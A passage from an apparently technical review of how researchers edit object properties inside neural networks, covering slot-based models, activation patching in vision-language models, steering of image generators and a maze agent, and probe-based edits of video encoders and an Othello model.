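uORF avoids some of this by giving the background its own slot and its own drawing network. Early in training, it also forbids object slots from drawing outside a box around the middle of the scene. Without the box, Yu and colleagues show pieces of the background attached to every object.

The usual segmentation score can miss the problem because it counts only pixels that belong to objects. In the rooms with chairs, uORF without a background slot scored 93.3 on this measure, compared with 88.8 for the full model. Over all pixels, it scored 42.3, compared with 78.8 for the full model. The version without a background slot also lost 3.3 decibels when a chair moved, so a high foreground score doesn't guarantee that a slot is safe to transfer.

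### Shadows and hidden parts

A shadow can be encoded in the object's slot or the background's. In videos with several lights, Kabra and colleagues found that SIMONe assigned each object's shadows to the object, while Slot Attention left them out of the object's region. Deleting an object's slot in Slot Attention should therefore leave its shadow on the floor. If the object's slot includes the shadow, deleting the slot removes both, but moving it to another scene may leave the shadow pointing the wrong way for that scene's lights. SIMONe partly remedies this because its decoder draws each object using a frame vector that encodes the lighting.

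uORF has no such remedy. The background's field depends only on the background's slot, so moving a chair can't darken the floor in its new place unless the chair's field contains the shadow itself. Soft shadows cover few pixels, and an error of this kind could easily fit within the 0.34 decibels that the move cost.

Hidden parts cause a similar problem. If a box hides the lower half of the green cylinder in the only picture of the donor scene, the encoder gets no direct evidence of that half. Training also does little to make a mixture decoder draw it correctly, because the box's mask covers it. The cylinder may then appear cut off in a recipient scene without the box. A first test should use fully visible donor objects, with partly hidden ones as a separate condition.

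DORSal's decoder can adjust the whole picture to the new set of slots. In Jabri and colleagues' examples of combined scenes, the transferred objects have shadows that suit their new surroundings. But the decoder can also add things that the edit didn't call for. On street photographs, removing one slot exposed part of a façade, and the decoder drew a tree there that wasn't in the original scene. A convincing picture from such a decoder may therefore depend as much on the decoder's training as on the slots.

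## Exchanging one property and holding the others fixed

Replacing the red cube's slot with the green cylinder's changes colour, shape and position all at once, so the exchange can succeed even if no part of the slot stands for green. Suppose the encoder gave each combination of properties an arbitrary vector, and the decoder had learned which object to draw for each. Deleting, inserting and exchanging whole objects would all work, but nothing in the cylinder's vector could be used to turn the cube green. *Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) describes ordinary slots as entangled in this sense. A new combination of a familiar colour and a familiar shape can then produce a completely unfamiliar slot.

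A finer edit would turn the red cube green but leave its shape, its position and the blue sphere unchanged. Researchers have tried changing a single number in the slot, adding a vector that represents the change from one colour to another, and overwriting a part of the slot reserved for one property.

### Changing one number at a time

van Bergen, Hübotter and Lanillos (2024), in *Object-centric proto-symbolic behavioural reasoning from pixels*, trained a network to push moving squares, ellipses and hearts to target places. It describes each object with 16 numbers. To find out what each number does, they encoded a scene, added 20 evenly spaced amounts between −1 and 1 to the same number in every object's vector, and decoded the results.

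In the example pictures, changing numbers 3 and 9 in the latent code moved the objects, changing numbers 4, 6 and 11 altered their colour, and changing number 14 altered their size. Shape and orientation seemed to be mixed across several numbers. Some numbers had no visible effect, though they might in other scenes.

The two position numbers move objects along two roughly perpendicular axes that are tilted relative to the picture, so changing either number alone moves the object diagonally. If the tilt were 30 degrees and both numbers used the same scale, moving an object 10 pixels to the right would require changing one number by the equivalent of 8.7 pixels and the other by 5. The training method may explain the tilt, because it rewards codes that change by the same amount at every time step when an object moves steadily, and any pair of tilted axes meets that requirement as well as an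 upright pair does.

Changing every object at once also hides some effects. If one number encodes how near an object is, raising it equally for all objects leaves the same object in front, and the picture may not change. Van Bergen and colleagues suspect this is why depth is missing from their pictures. Editing one of two overlapping objects would be a better test.

### Adding a difference vector

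A property may correspond to a direction in the latent space even if no single latent number encodes it. Subtracting the slot of a red cube from the slot of an otherwise identical blue cube gives a "red to blue" vector. Adding this vector to the slot of a red sphere should give the slot of a blue sphere. This applies the scene algebra of the Generative Query Network to one object, and it is exact if the slot is a sum of one term per property.

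*LinSlot*, from October 2026, tests how closely this holds, using sets of four pictures. The first two differ in one property of one object, such as a cube that is red in one and blue in the other. The last two show the same change on an object that differs from the first in at least one other way, such as a sphere. Each pair gives an estimate of the "red to blue" vector, and the paper computes the cosine similarity of the two estimates. For comparison, it does the same for changes in different properties.

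The test uses scenes from four datasets. CLEVR-Easy has two or three objects that vary only in colour, shape and position. CLEVR-Hard also varies material and size, and has 137 colours. CLEVR-Tex has textured objects and backgrounds. MOVi-C has videos of more complex objects against natural backgrounds, and the paper uses single frames from them. SLATE+ is a slot model with a transformer decoder, and SlotDiffusion and CODA have diffusion decoders.

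| Scenes | Model | Same change | Different properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Easy | Slot Attention | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| CLEVR-Easy | SLATE+ | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| CLEVR-Hard | Slot Attention | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| CLEVR-Hard | SLATE+ | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SLATE+ | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| CLEVR-Tex | SlotDiffusion | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| MOVi-C | CODA | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The same change gives more similar vectors in every row, so the slots have some of the structure that the arithmetic needs. But a similarity of 0.66 still leaves a large error. Suppose both difference vectors have length 1, and we add the one measured on the cube to the slot of the red sphere. The edit reduces the distance to the true slot of a blue sphere only from 1 to √(2 − 2 × 0.66) = 0.82. With CODA's similarity of 0.22, the edit increases the distance to 1.25.

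Averaging the difference vectors over many pairs should reduce the distance. If each vector is the sum of a shared part and an independent error, adding only the shared part gives a distance of √(1 − 0.66) = 0.58 for Slot Attention and 0.88 for CODA.

As with scene algebra, the decoder may still produce the right image from an inexact code. *LinSlot* shows edited images in which the chosen property changes as intended, with both simple and diffusion decoders. However, it doesn't score them, so we don't know how often an edit fails or also changes something else.

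The paper attributes CODA's low similarity to slots that split or merge objects. This is plausible because subtracting the slot of half a cube from the slot of a whole one gives much more than a colour change. But CODA is the only model in the table that was tested on MOVi-C, and it wasn't tested on the simpler scenes, so the low similarity could come from the model, the scenes or both.

The comparison with different properties is also lenient, because it doesn't show whether "red to blue" differs from "red to green". If every colour has its own perpendicular direction of equal length in the code, the vectors for those two changes have a similarity of 0.5 because both subtract red. A score of 0.66 for the same change is not far above that. Comparing different changes of the same property would show whether the vector specifies the new colour or mostly removes the old one.

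*LinSlot* also measured how many directions each property takes up. It computed the participation ratio of each property's difference vectors, which is roughly the number of directions that account for most of their variation. For SLATE+ on CLEVR-Hard, whose slots have 192 numbers, the ratio was 8.1 for position, 7.2 for colour and 3.2 for material, so each property takes up a small part of the slot but more than one direction. There are only two materials, so if a slot were a pure sum of one vector per property, all the difference vectors for material would lie along one line and the ratio would be 1. The excess must come from errors in the slots or from material changes that depend on the object's other properties.

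Difference vectors also have a practical drawback. The researcher has to know the object's current colour before changing it, because "red to blue" is only the right vector for a red object. Overwriting part of the slot doesn't require this.

### Swapping blocks within slots

SysBinder, a model by Singh and colleagues, divides each slot into blocks, each intended to describe one property. It has 8 blocks of 256 numbers for CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex and 16 blocks of 128 numbers for CLEVR-Hard. Singh and colleagues do not specify which block should hold which property.

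SysBinder gathers information about each object in the same way as Slot Attention. It then cuts this information into equal segments, one per block, and a separate small network updates each block from its own segment. Finally, each block b has to pass through a bottleneck. The model keeps 64 learned vectors, or prototypes, for each block position, and replaces b with a weighted average of them:

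new b = Σ_k w_k C_k, with w_k = exp(b · C_k / √d) / Σ_l exp(b · C_l / √d)

Here C_k is the k-th prototype and d is the number of values in a block. The bottleneck limits what a block can express, which makes it less likely to describe several properties at once. When Singh and colleagues removed the bottleneck, the model still separated the objects and probes predicted their properties just as well, but the disentanglement and completeness scores fell significantly.

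After training, the researchers have to work out what each block represents. Singh and colleagues sorted each block's values into 12 clusters and looked at the objects in each cluster. On CLEVR-Tex, clustering the values of one block grouped the spheres together even though their textures looked very different. To edit a picture, they swapped the blocks for one property between the slots of two objects and decoded the result. For our table, swapping the colour blocks should give a blue cube on the left and a red sphere on the right.

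Their evidence for these swaps consists of example pictures. *LinSlot* repeated the test with the best of its SysBinder training runs and found that swaps worked on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Tex, but that even this run did poorly at swapping size on CLEVR-Hard. It also shows pictures without giving a success rate. Size swaps possibly failed because an object's size in the picture depends on its distance from the camera as well as its real size, so a block for size may need to be consistent with the block for position.

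Singh and colleagues aimed for each SysBinder block to represent a factor such as shape or colour, but they write that their model's performance is "still far from perfect". With four blocks, the disentanglement and completeness scores were low even on CLEVR-Easy, which has only three properties. Later work can make the blocks sound more reliable than they were in these tests. For example, *Neural Concept Binder* (2024), which builds on SysBinder, describes each block as representing such a factor.

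We can check for leftover information without knowing the true picture. Swapping the colour blocks of our cube and sphere should give the same scene as swapping both their shape and position blocks. The two edited codes combine the labelled blocks in the same way and differ only in which unlabelled blocks go with them. If the decoded pictures differ, the unlabelled blocks also affect the decoder's output.

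SysBinder's decoder is autoregressive, so swapping a property between two objects may also change how it draws a third. A mixture decoder avoids this, but disentanglement and completeness dropped sharply when Singh and colleagues tried one.

### Placing one object's appearance at another's position

Position and size can also have fixed places in the slot from the start. Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Slot Attention*, compute them from the slot's attention map. If w_n is the share of a slot's attention that falls on region n, and u_n is that region's coordinate, then

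p = Σ_n w_n u_n and s = √(Σ_n w_n (u_n − p)²)

The position p is the centre of the attention map, and the scale s is its spread. If a slot puts weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 on regions at −0.5, −0.3 and −0.1 along the horizontal axis, then p is −0.3 and s is 0.14. The encoder and decoder both replace the picture's coordinates u_n with (u_n − p)/s, which are measured from the object's centre in units of its size. A cube that moves or grows keeps the same coordinates in this frame, so the appearance vector, which is the rest of the slot, need not change.

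This let Biza and colleagues match ordinary Slot Attention on pictures of simple shapes with a quarter to half as many training pictures. Their model also did better when the training objects appeared only in the left half of the picture and the test objects could appear anywhere. These results measure how well the model finds objects, not what the decoder draws when someone changes p or s by hand.

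In *GeoCo-SAVi* (September 2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues tested this by retraining Invariant Slot Attention (ISA) on Obj3D, a set of simple scenes with moving coloured solids, and making two main kinds of edit. Their version of ISA has one scale number per object, whereas the original has separate horizontal and vertical scales.

- *Scale edit*: multiply s by 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5 and measure the radius of the drawn object. The slope of the logarithm of the radius against the logarithm of the factor should be 1.
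- *Appearance transplant*: combine the donor's appearance vector with the recipient's position and scale, (a_donor, p_recipient, s_recipient). The donor's colour and shape should appear at the recipient's place and size.

The study compared ISA with SlotAug, which learns to follow editing commands from altered training pictures, and with its own model, GeoCo-SAVi. GeoCo-SAVi's decoder has filters that widen in proportion to s. Its training also includes appearance transplants, with a penalty if the transplanted object's centre or radius doesn't match the recipient's.

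The overlap scores in the table are twice the area shared by the edited object and its target, divided by the sum of their areas. The target is the model's own unedited mask, moved and resized as the edit requires. The "no edit" columns show the score for the unedited recipient.

| Model | Slope of radius | Scale overlap (%) | No edit (%) | Centre shift after transplant | Transplant overlap (%) | No edit (%) |
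|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | 0.09 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 0.044 | 75.7 | 69.5 |
| SlotAug | 0.54 | 82.2 | 63.5 | 0.032 | 78.2 | 77.8 |
| GeoCo-SAVi | 1.03 | 92.7 | 63.5 | 0.012 | 91.1 | 80.0 |

With a slope of 0.09, doubling ISA's scale number would enlarge the object's radius by only about 7%. ISA's score for scale edits is almost the same as for no edit. The centre shifts are measured on a grid from −1 to 1, so in these 64-pixel-wide pictures a transplant moves the object by about 1.4 pixels with ISA and 0.4 pixels with GeoCo-SAVi.

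A number labelled "scale" therefore doesn't necessarily control the size of the drawn object, even if the two are correlated. In unedited scenes, ISA's scale number does follow the drawn object's size, with an R² of 0.66 for a linear fit. But the encoder computes both the scale and the appearance vector from the same object, so the appearance vector can also encode size. Training on reconstruction never pairs a large object's appearance with a small object's scale, so it never penalises a decoder that takes size from the appearance vector.

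ISA's position number, by contrast, is off from the centre of the drawn object by 0.105 on average, or about 3.3 pixels, but changing it moves the object by roughly the right amount. Position edits scored 86% for overlap, compared with 35% for no edit. An offset that stays the same as the object moves makes the number an inaccurate reading of position, but does little harm when moving the object.

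Huang and colleagues also transplanted appearance in videos from MOVi-C, keeping the edit in place for all 24 frames. They compared GeoCo-SAVi with STAITUS, another model that separates appearance from position and scale. Over 238 pairs of videos, GeoCo-SAVi scored 74% and STAITUS 45%. The unedited recipients would have scored 58% and 47%, so the edit raised GeoCo-SAVi's score by 16 points and lowered STAITUS's by 2.

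The overlap scores depend on each model's own masks and ignore colour. As an independent check, Huang and colleagues cut the donor object out of its picture, pasted it into the recipient's picture at the right place and size, and compared the edited region with each model's output. GeoCo-SAVi was still ahead, but by much less. Its squared error after a transplant was about 22% lower than ISA's on Obj3D and 14% lower than STAITUS's on MOVi-C. Its advantage seems to come mostly from putting the object in the right place at the right size, and less from reproducing its appearance.

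A transplant also can't be used to test whether colour is separable from shape, because the appearance vector contains both. Replacing the red cube's appearance vector with a green cylinder's changes both properties, just as swapping the whole slot does. Turning the cube green without changing its shape would still require a difference vector or a block within the appearance vector.

GeoCo-SAVi was trained on transplants, so its success shows that a model can be taught to separate appearance from position and scale, but gives little reason to expect the same of a model trained only to reconstruct images. ISA, which Huang and colleagues trained on reconstruction alone, is better evidence about such models, and it separated appearance from position only partially and from scale hardly at all. When they removed the main transplant penalty from GeoCo-SAVi, the centre shift rose from 0.012 to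 0.031, most of the way to ISA's 0.044. Replacing GeoCo-SAVi's special decoder with a conventional one lowered the slope for scale from 1.03 to 0.72, still far above ISA's 0.09, so the change in training probably contributed more than the change in the decoder.

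## Editing objects inside networks with no separate object vectors

With slots, a researcher knows roughly which numbers describe the red cube. Most large vision, video and vision-language networks have no slots. They encode our table as a grid of patch vectors, and many of them output an answer, a prediction or an action instead of an image. To replace the cube in such a network, a researcher has to find it in the code and then judge the edit from an output that reflects only a small part of the scene.

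### Finding the object

The simplest method is still to take the patch vectors under the cube's mask. But other vectors often contain information about the cube too, because every layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for these networks, uses attention to copy information between vectors.

One can also move the vectors along a probe's direction or add a difference vector, as with slots. If one direction isn't enough, one can use the subspace spanned by several and replace only the part of each vector that lies in it.

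The choice of layer matters too. A vision-language model puts the patch vectors and the vectors for the question's words in one sequence, and computes its answer from the last vector. The cube's colour must therefore pass from the patches to the last vector at some layer. Editing the patches after that layer no longer changes the answer, however well they describe the cube.

### Activation patching with numbers

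Activation patching is the interchange intervention applied to a network's internal values. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) describes the usual steps for vision-language models. Suppose the recipient picture shows our red cube and blue sphere, and the donor picture is identical except that the cube is green. We ask the model "What colour is the cube?" about each picture.

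1. Run the model on the donor picture and save the cube's patch vectors at layer 10.
2. Run it on the recipient picture and record its scores for "red" and "green".
3. Run it on the recipient picture again, but overwrite the cube's patch vectors at layer 10 with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run and compare the new scores with the old.

The scores are logits, which the model computes for every possible next word. A higher logit means a higher probability. Here are some invented ones, including a second patch at layer 20:

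| Run | "Red" | "Green" | Green minus red | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 9 | 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Donor | 2 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Recipient, patched at layer 10 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Recipient, patched at layer 20 | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0.14 |

The last column uses a formula from Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*:

restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_recipient) / (Δ_donor − Δ_recipient)

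where Δ is the difference between the two logits. The patch at layer 10 moves the model a little more than halfway to the donor's answer, (2 + 6)/(8 + 6) = 0.57, which is enough to change "red" to "green". The patch at layer 20 has little effect, presumably because other vectors have already received the colour by then.

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) computes restoration from probabilities instead. If red and green are the only plausible answers, the patch at layer 10 raises the probability of green from 0.2% to 88%, so restoration is 0.88 rather than 0.57. At layer 20, it is 0.02 rather than 0.14. Restoration scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

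The *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes, has a different problem because it depends on how confident the model was before the edit. With a restoration of 0.4, our example would move only from −6 to −0.4 and stay red, but a recipient that started at −2 would reach +2 and flip. Researchers also usually keep only pairs that the model answers correctly before the edit, so neither measure covers scenes that the model gets wrong.

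Some studies use noise instead of a donor picture. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether a given object was in a picture. They added enough noise to the patch vectors to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one component of the network at a time. Suppressing the components they linked to wrong answers reduced false reports of objects by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. But noise, like overwriting with an average, erases everything at once, so this kind of patching can't show which object or property a component carries.

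### Image generators and a maze agent

Edits are easiest to judge in networks that generate images, because the result is visible. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied generative adversarial networks, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture of, for example, a church or a kitchen. They compared each unit's activity across a picture with a segmentation of that picture and found units that were active wherever there was a tree. Setting these units to zero removed trees, and setting the units for doors to a high value could add a door at a chosen place.

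The surroundings affected the outcome, so a door could appear on a building but not in the sky. In conference rooms, people and curtains vanished almost completely, while tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but stayed. Perhaps other units also encoded the tables, or later layers drew them anyway because nearly every conference room in the training pictures had a table.

A year later, Yang, Shen and Zhou compared edits at different layers in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*. Early layers mainly controlled a room's layout, middle layers its objects, later layers attributes such as lighting, and the last layers its colour scheme. An edit to an object can therefore fail just because it was made at the wrong layer.

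Diffusion models have since largely replaced these generators. In *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg fitted linear probes to the internal activations of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. The probes could recover depth and the outline of the main object early in the process, when the picture still looked like noise to a person. They then changed the activations until the probe's output showed the object in a different place. The finished picture tended to show the object there too, even though the text and the random starting point were the same.

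A diffusion model repeats its computation at every denoising step, so editing it requires choosing steps as well as layers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for studying video encoders instead. Other researchers attached diffusion decoders to slots, which restored the ability to edit one object at a time.

When a network controls an agent, the agent's route can show the effect of an edit. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that steers a mouse through a maze towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. They could direct the mouse towards a place with no cheese by setting values in these channels by hand or by copying them from a run with the cheese elsewhere.

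This gave them only partial control. They describe the network's representation of the goal as redundant and distributed, so the channels they left alone probably still encoded the cheese's real location. The trained mouse also often headed for the top right corner wherever the cheese was, because the cheese had always been near that corner during training. A mouse that goes there after an edit is poor evidence that the edit worked.

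### Which patches belong together

Selecting patches by place requires a mask, but a network may itself encode which patches belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this on image encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP. Their probes received two patch vectors, x and y, from the same photograph and predicted whether both patches lay on the same object. The best probe was

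P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ project the two vectors into a smaller space, where the probe multiplies them, and σ turns the result into a probability. Attention compares patches in much the same way. A linear probe did much worse because it only adds a score for x to a score for y, and that sum can't express whether x and y match.

With DINOv2-Large, the probe was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". That is a skill of 0.64 on the scale introduced for probes. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% with CLIP (a skill of 0.38) and 76.3% (0.14) with MAE, an encoder that learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures. The tested CLIP and MAE encoders have similar architectures, so the difference between them probably comes from their training.

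Li and colleagues then assume that each patch vector is a sum, h = f + b. The feature part f describes properties of the patch such as texture and shape, and the binding part b ties it to other patches on the same object. If a picture contains two identical cars, matching patches should have almost the same f, so subtracting one vector from the other leaves mostly a difference in b. With four copies of a car, the differences between one car's patches and the matching patches on the others formed three separate clusters, one for each of the other cars.

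In a picture with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers distinguished the individual cars, but later layers increasingly grouped them together. A middle layer is therefore the place to look when editing one of two similar objects.

To remove the binding signal, they took the part of each vector that the probe uses at layer 18 and shuffled it among the patches of the same picture. They also tried to improve the signal by replacing each patch's binding part with the average over its object, as defined by the true masks. They retrained the segmentation models for each condition. The first two columns of scores are average intersection-over-union.

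| Binding part | Object classes (%) | Individual objects (%) | DINO training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.618 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.659 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.675 |
| Object's average | 43.59 | 37.02 | – |

Shuffling lowered the score for individual objects by about a fifth and the score for classes by about a ninth, as we would expect if b mainly separates individuals. But the split may not be clean, because two patches of the same class are more likely to lie on the same object. Class information would therefore help the probe, and shuffling would scramble that too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the split is an assumption and that they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance. Shuffling a random subspace of the same size would show how much of the loss is specific to binding. A more direct test would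 be to give some of the cube's patches the sphere's binding part and check whether the segmentation assigns them to the sphere.

### Exchanging information between pictures in vision-language models

In a vision-language model, the vectors one has to replace depend on the question. Salazar and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of pictures, a donor and a recipient, with the same question but different answers. At every layer, they replaced the recipient's vectors for the question's words, except the last vector, with the donor's, and left the patch vectors unchanged. The word vectors then carried information from the donor picture, while the patch vectors carried information from the recipient. The table shows how often the model gave the donor picture's answer.

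| Question | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| What is the object? | 0% | 3.3% |
| Where is one object relative to another? | 98% | 91.4% |
| Where in the picture is the object? | 0% | 89.9% |

An object's identity apparently goes straight from the patches to the last vector. A spatial relation passes through the words of the question first, so replacing the patches works only in earlier layers. The route for an object's position in the picture depends on which pictures are used. When the prompt listed the possible answers, identity passed through the words too.

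These routes can substitute for each other. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the model switched to the route through the words and still answered correctly. They therefore rely mainly on patching, because blocking a route can reveal what a model can do without it rather than what it normally does.

Colour seems to behave like identity. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested nine models on conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model has learned to expect. Replacing only the text vectors changed 0% to 2% of the answers. In the LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, replacing only the image vectors had 97% to 101% of the effect of replacing the whole sequence. In Qwen2-VL, the figure was 70%, so the text vectors probably held some of the relevant information too.

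#### Exchanging positions

Positions are harder to exchange because the background also encodes them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* isolates this information using two images, a recipient and a donor. For example, the recipient has a red square on the left, a green one in the middle and a blue one on the right, and the prompt asks for the colour to the left of green. In the donor, the red and blue squares are swapped. The experiment overwrites the recipient's left strip, meaning the square and the background in line with it, with the donor's right strip, and overwrites the recipient's right strip with the donor's left strip.

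Each strip contains a square of the same colour as before, so the edit changes only what the vectors encode about order. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the answer switched from red to blue at every layer up to about layer 24.

The strips are large, though. This model divides the picture into 12 by 12 patches. Each square covers four patches, and each strip is four patches wide. If the strips run the full height of the picture, together they contain 96 of the 144 vectors. In Gemma-3-4b, where the strips are narrower, they would contain 96 of 256, and the edit still worked. The edit is therefore more specific than replacing the whole picture, but it covers much more than the two objects.

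Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, compared a local edit with a complete one in three models. The donor picture showed the same objects with two of them in exchanged positions, and the question asked how those two were arranged. These are the shares of answers that changed to the donor's:

| Model | All image vectors | The two objects and their strips |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 62.9% | 34.0% |
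| InternVL3.5 | 69.1% | 11.6% |
| Pixtral | 51.2% | 5.1% |

The figures understate the effect of editing at the best layer because they are averages over all layers, including those where the edit comes too late to matter. In a layer-by-layer test, replacing all the image vectors restored the donor's answer almost every time. But the gap between the columns is still large, especially for InternVL and Pixtral. Evidently, either most of the position information these models used was outside the selected patches, or the rest of the picture conflicted with the edit strongly enough to override it.

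The same edits shifted the position information in the vectors for the objects' names in the question. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that relations pass through the words.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited these word vectors directly in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*. They placed each object in every cell of a 4 by 4 grid, saved the vector for its name each time, and subtracted that object's average vector over all 16 cells. They then averaged the remainders over many objects to get one vector per cell, which they call a spatial ID. To move a dog from left to right, one subtracts the ID for the left from the vector for "dog" and adds the ID for the right.

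Spatial IDs chosen to reverse each model's belief about left and right switched a median of 64.6% of beliefs across eleven models. Random vectors of the same length switched 29.5%, which suggests that the edit was strong enough to disrupt the model. Kang and colleagues report scaling the IDs to five times the length of the vector they edit, so the edited code would probably be unlike those the model normally produces. The difference of 35 percentage points is better evidence for spatial IDs than the 64.6% alone.

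#### Moving a colour or moving a pointer

After an edit, a model may give another object's colour even if the edit didn't move any colour information. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, showed this in Qwen2-VL-7B with four objects on a 2 by 2 grid, each with a unique colour and shape. The model had to complete a sentence such as "the color of the square is".

Attention uses two vectors for each patch. The *key* determines how strongly other vectors attend to the patch, and the *value* is the information they receive from it. Assouel and colleagues measured the average difference between the keys of objects at places A and B, and used it to exchange the two places:

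new K_A = K_A + D and new K_B = K_B − D, with D = average of (K_B − K_A)

The edit left the values, which carry the colours, unchanged. When applied to layers 21 to 28, it made the model give the colour of the object at B instead of A with an efficacy of 93% to 99%, depending on the places. It was far less effective when applied to all layers, or only to layers before 21. The model apparently locates the square and then uses its place as a pointer to fetch the colour.

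For our table, suppose we patch the model's last vector and its answer about the cube changes from red to blue. Either the patch contained blue, or it pointed the model to the sphere. A donor with different colours can distinguish these explanations. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* used such a donor and replaced only the last vector. In its example, the correct answer is red for the recipient and black for the donor, and the donor's question asks about a place where the recipient has a blue object. Qwen2-VL-7B still answered red after patches up to layer 19. It answered blue after patches at layers 20 to 22, so the vector contained a pointer at those layers. From layer 23 it answered black, so the vector contained the colour itself.

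Better pointers can also correct errors. Qwen2-VL-7B makes more mistakes when objects share colours and shapes. On 4 by 4 grids, its accuracy was 79% with distinct objects and 59% with similar ones. Assouel and colleagues replaced the last vector at layer 18 with an average from trials where the objects were distinct and the target was in the same place. This raised accuracy with similar objects from 59% to 70%.

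*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* tested a related edit on photographs, adding the directions of position probes to every patch vector. The edit corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about spatial relations, but this figure overstates the benefit because it uses the best strength for each picture. With a strength chosen on other pictures, the edit corrected 10 of 31 errors about left and right, while random directions corrected 5.

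### Editing motion in video encoders

A video encoder turns a clip into vectors for patches of space and time. Joseph and colleagues studied V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the vectors for hidden or future patches. They rendered clips of a ball rolling in one of eight directions and fitted linear probes at every layer. Speed was readable from the early layers, but direction became clearly readable only about a third of the way through the network.

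At that depth, the direction also spreads across the frame. Probes could recover it from individual patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. Replacing only the patches that show the ball would probably leave the old direction in the rest of the code.

The direction is also spread across many dimensions. Joseph and colleagues fitted a probe for it, removed the dimensions the probe used, and fitted another probe to the remaining code. They could repeat this dozens of times before the probes failed. To edit the direction, they combined the dimensions used by these probes into a subspace, changed the code within it until all the probes read out the desired direction, and left the rest unchanged.

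Joseph and colleagues built the edit from 240 training clips and checked it with a separate probe trained on 103 other clips. Checking it with the probes used for the edit would have proved little, because the edit sets their predictions by design. The researchers tried to change every clip's direction to 90 degrees. Editing with 20 probes reduced the average distance between the separate probe's predictions and this target from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees. With one to five probes, it stayed above 50 degrees.

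It makes sense that a few probes weren't enough. If 20 parts of the code each contain the direction and a new probe weights them equally, changing one part changes only a twentieth of the information that probe uses. The edit changed the encoded direction in a way that carried over to another probe, but this doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 uses the direction, because that probe isn't part of the network. To test this, one could run the model's own predictor on the edited code and check whether the predicted ball changes course.

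*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) tests its edits only with the probe that supplied their direction. Alam fitted this probe to layer 5 of VideoMAE, a 12-layer video encoder, to distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones, such as a clip in which an object vanishes. The probe was right about 70% of the time. Alam then added a vector of length 5 in the probe's direction to every patch vector. The probe classified all 72 test clips as impossible after this edit, and all 72 as possible when the added vector pointed the opposite way.

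At layer 5, a large enough α guarantees this result. As with Zhang's pushes on IRIS, the edit changes the probe's reading by a fixed amount for a given α, whatever the clip shows and whether or not the network uses that direction.

Alam also added the vector at other layers. Adding it at layer 6 or later changed none of the classifications, but it could not have, because the probe reads layer 5, which the network computes first. This result therefore doesn't support Alam's conclusion that the effect is localised to layer 5 and earlier. The edits at layers 0 to 4 are somewhat more informative, because the vector had to persist until layer 5 to affect the probe. However, each transformer layer adds its output to its input, so an added vector tends to persist even if nothing uses it. Alam suggests decoding the edited codes into video as future work, which would show whether the edit affects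 anything besides the probe.

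## Testing whether a readable property can also be set

One way to edit a property is to change the code until a probe outputs the desired value. Joseph et al. and Alam both did this with video encoders, but they checked the results only with probes.

Brodjian and colleagues used simulators to determine what the network should predict after an edit. They trained the same kind of network on more than a dozen small simulated worlds, changed an object's colour or position in the latent code, and compared the network's next prediction with the simulator's output after the same change. How well a probe could read a property was a poor predictor of whether they could set it by editing the code.

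### Earlier edits of an Othello board

Their method comes from work on Othello, a game where two players take turns placing black and white pieces on an 8 by 8 board. Each move has to trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network never received a picture of the board, but only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves.

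A nonlinear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with a 1.7% error rate at the best layer. To flip a piece, Li and colleagues adjusted the code until the probe classified it as the other colour, then counted the network's mistakes about which moves were legal on the edited board. Across 1,000 boards, the average number of mistakes fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

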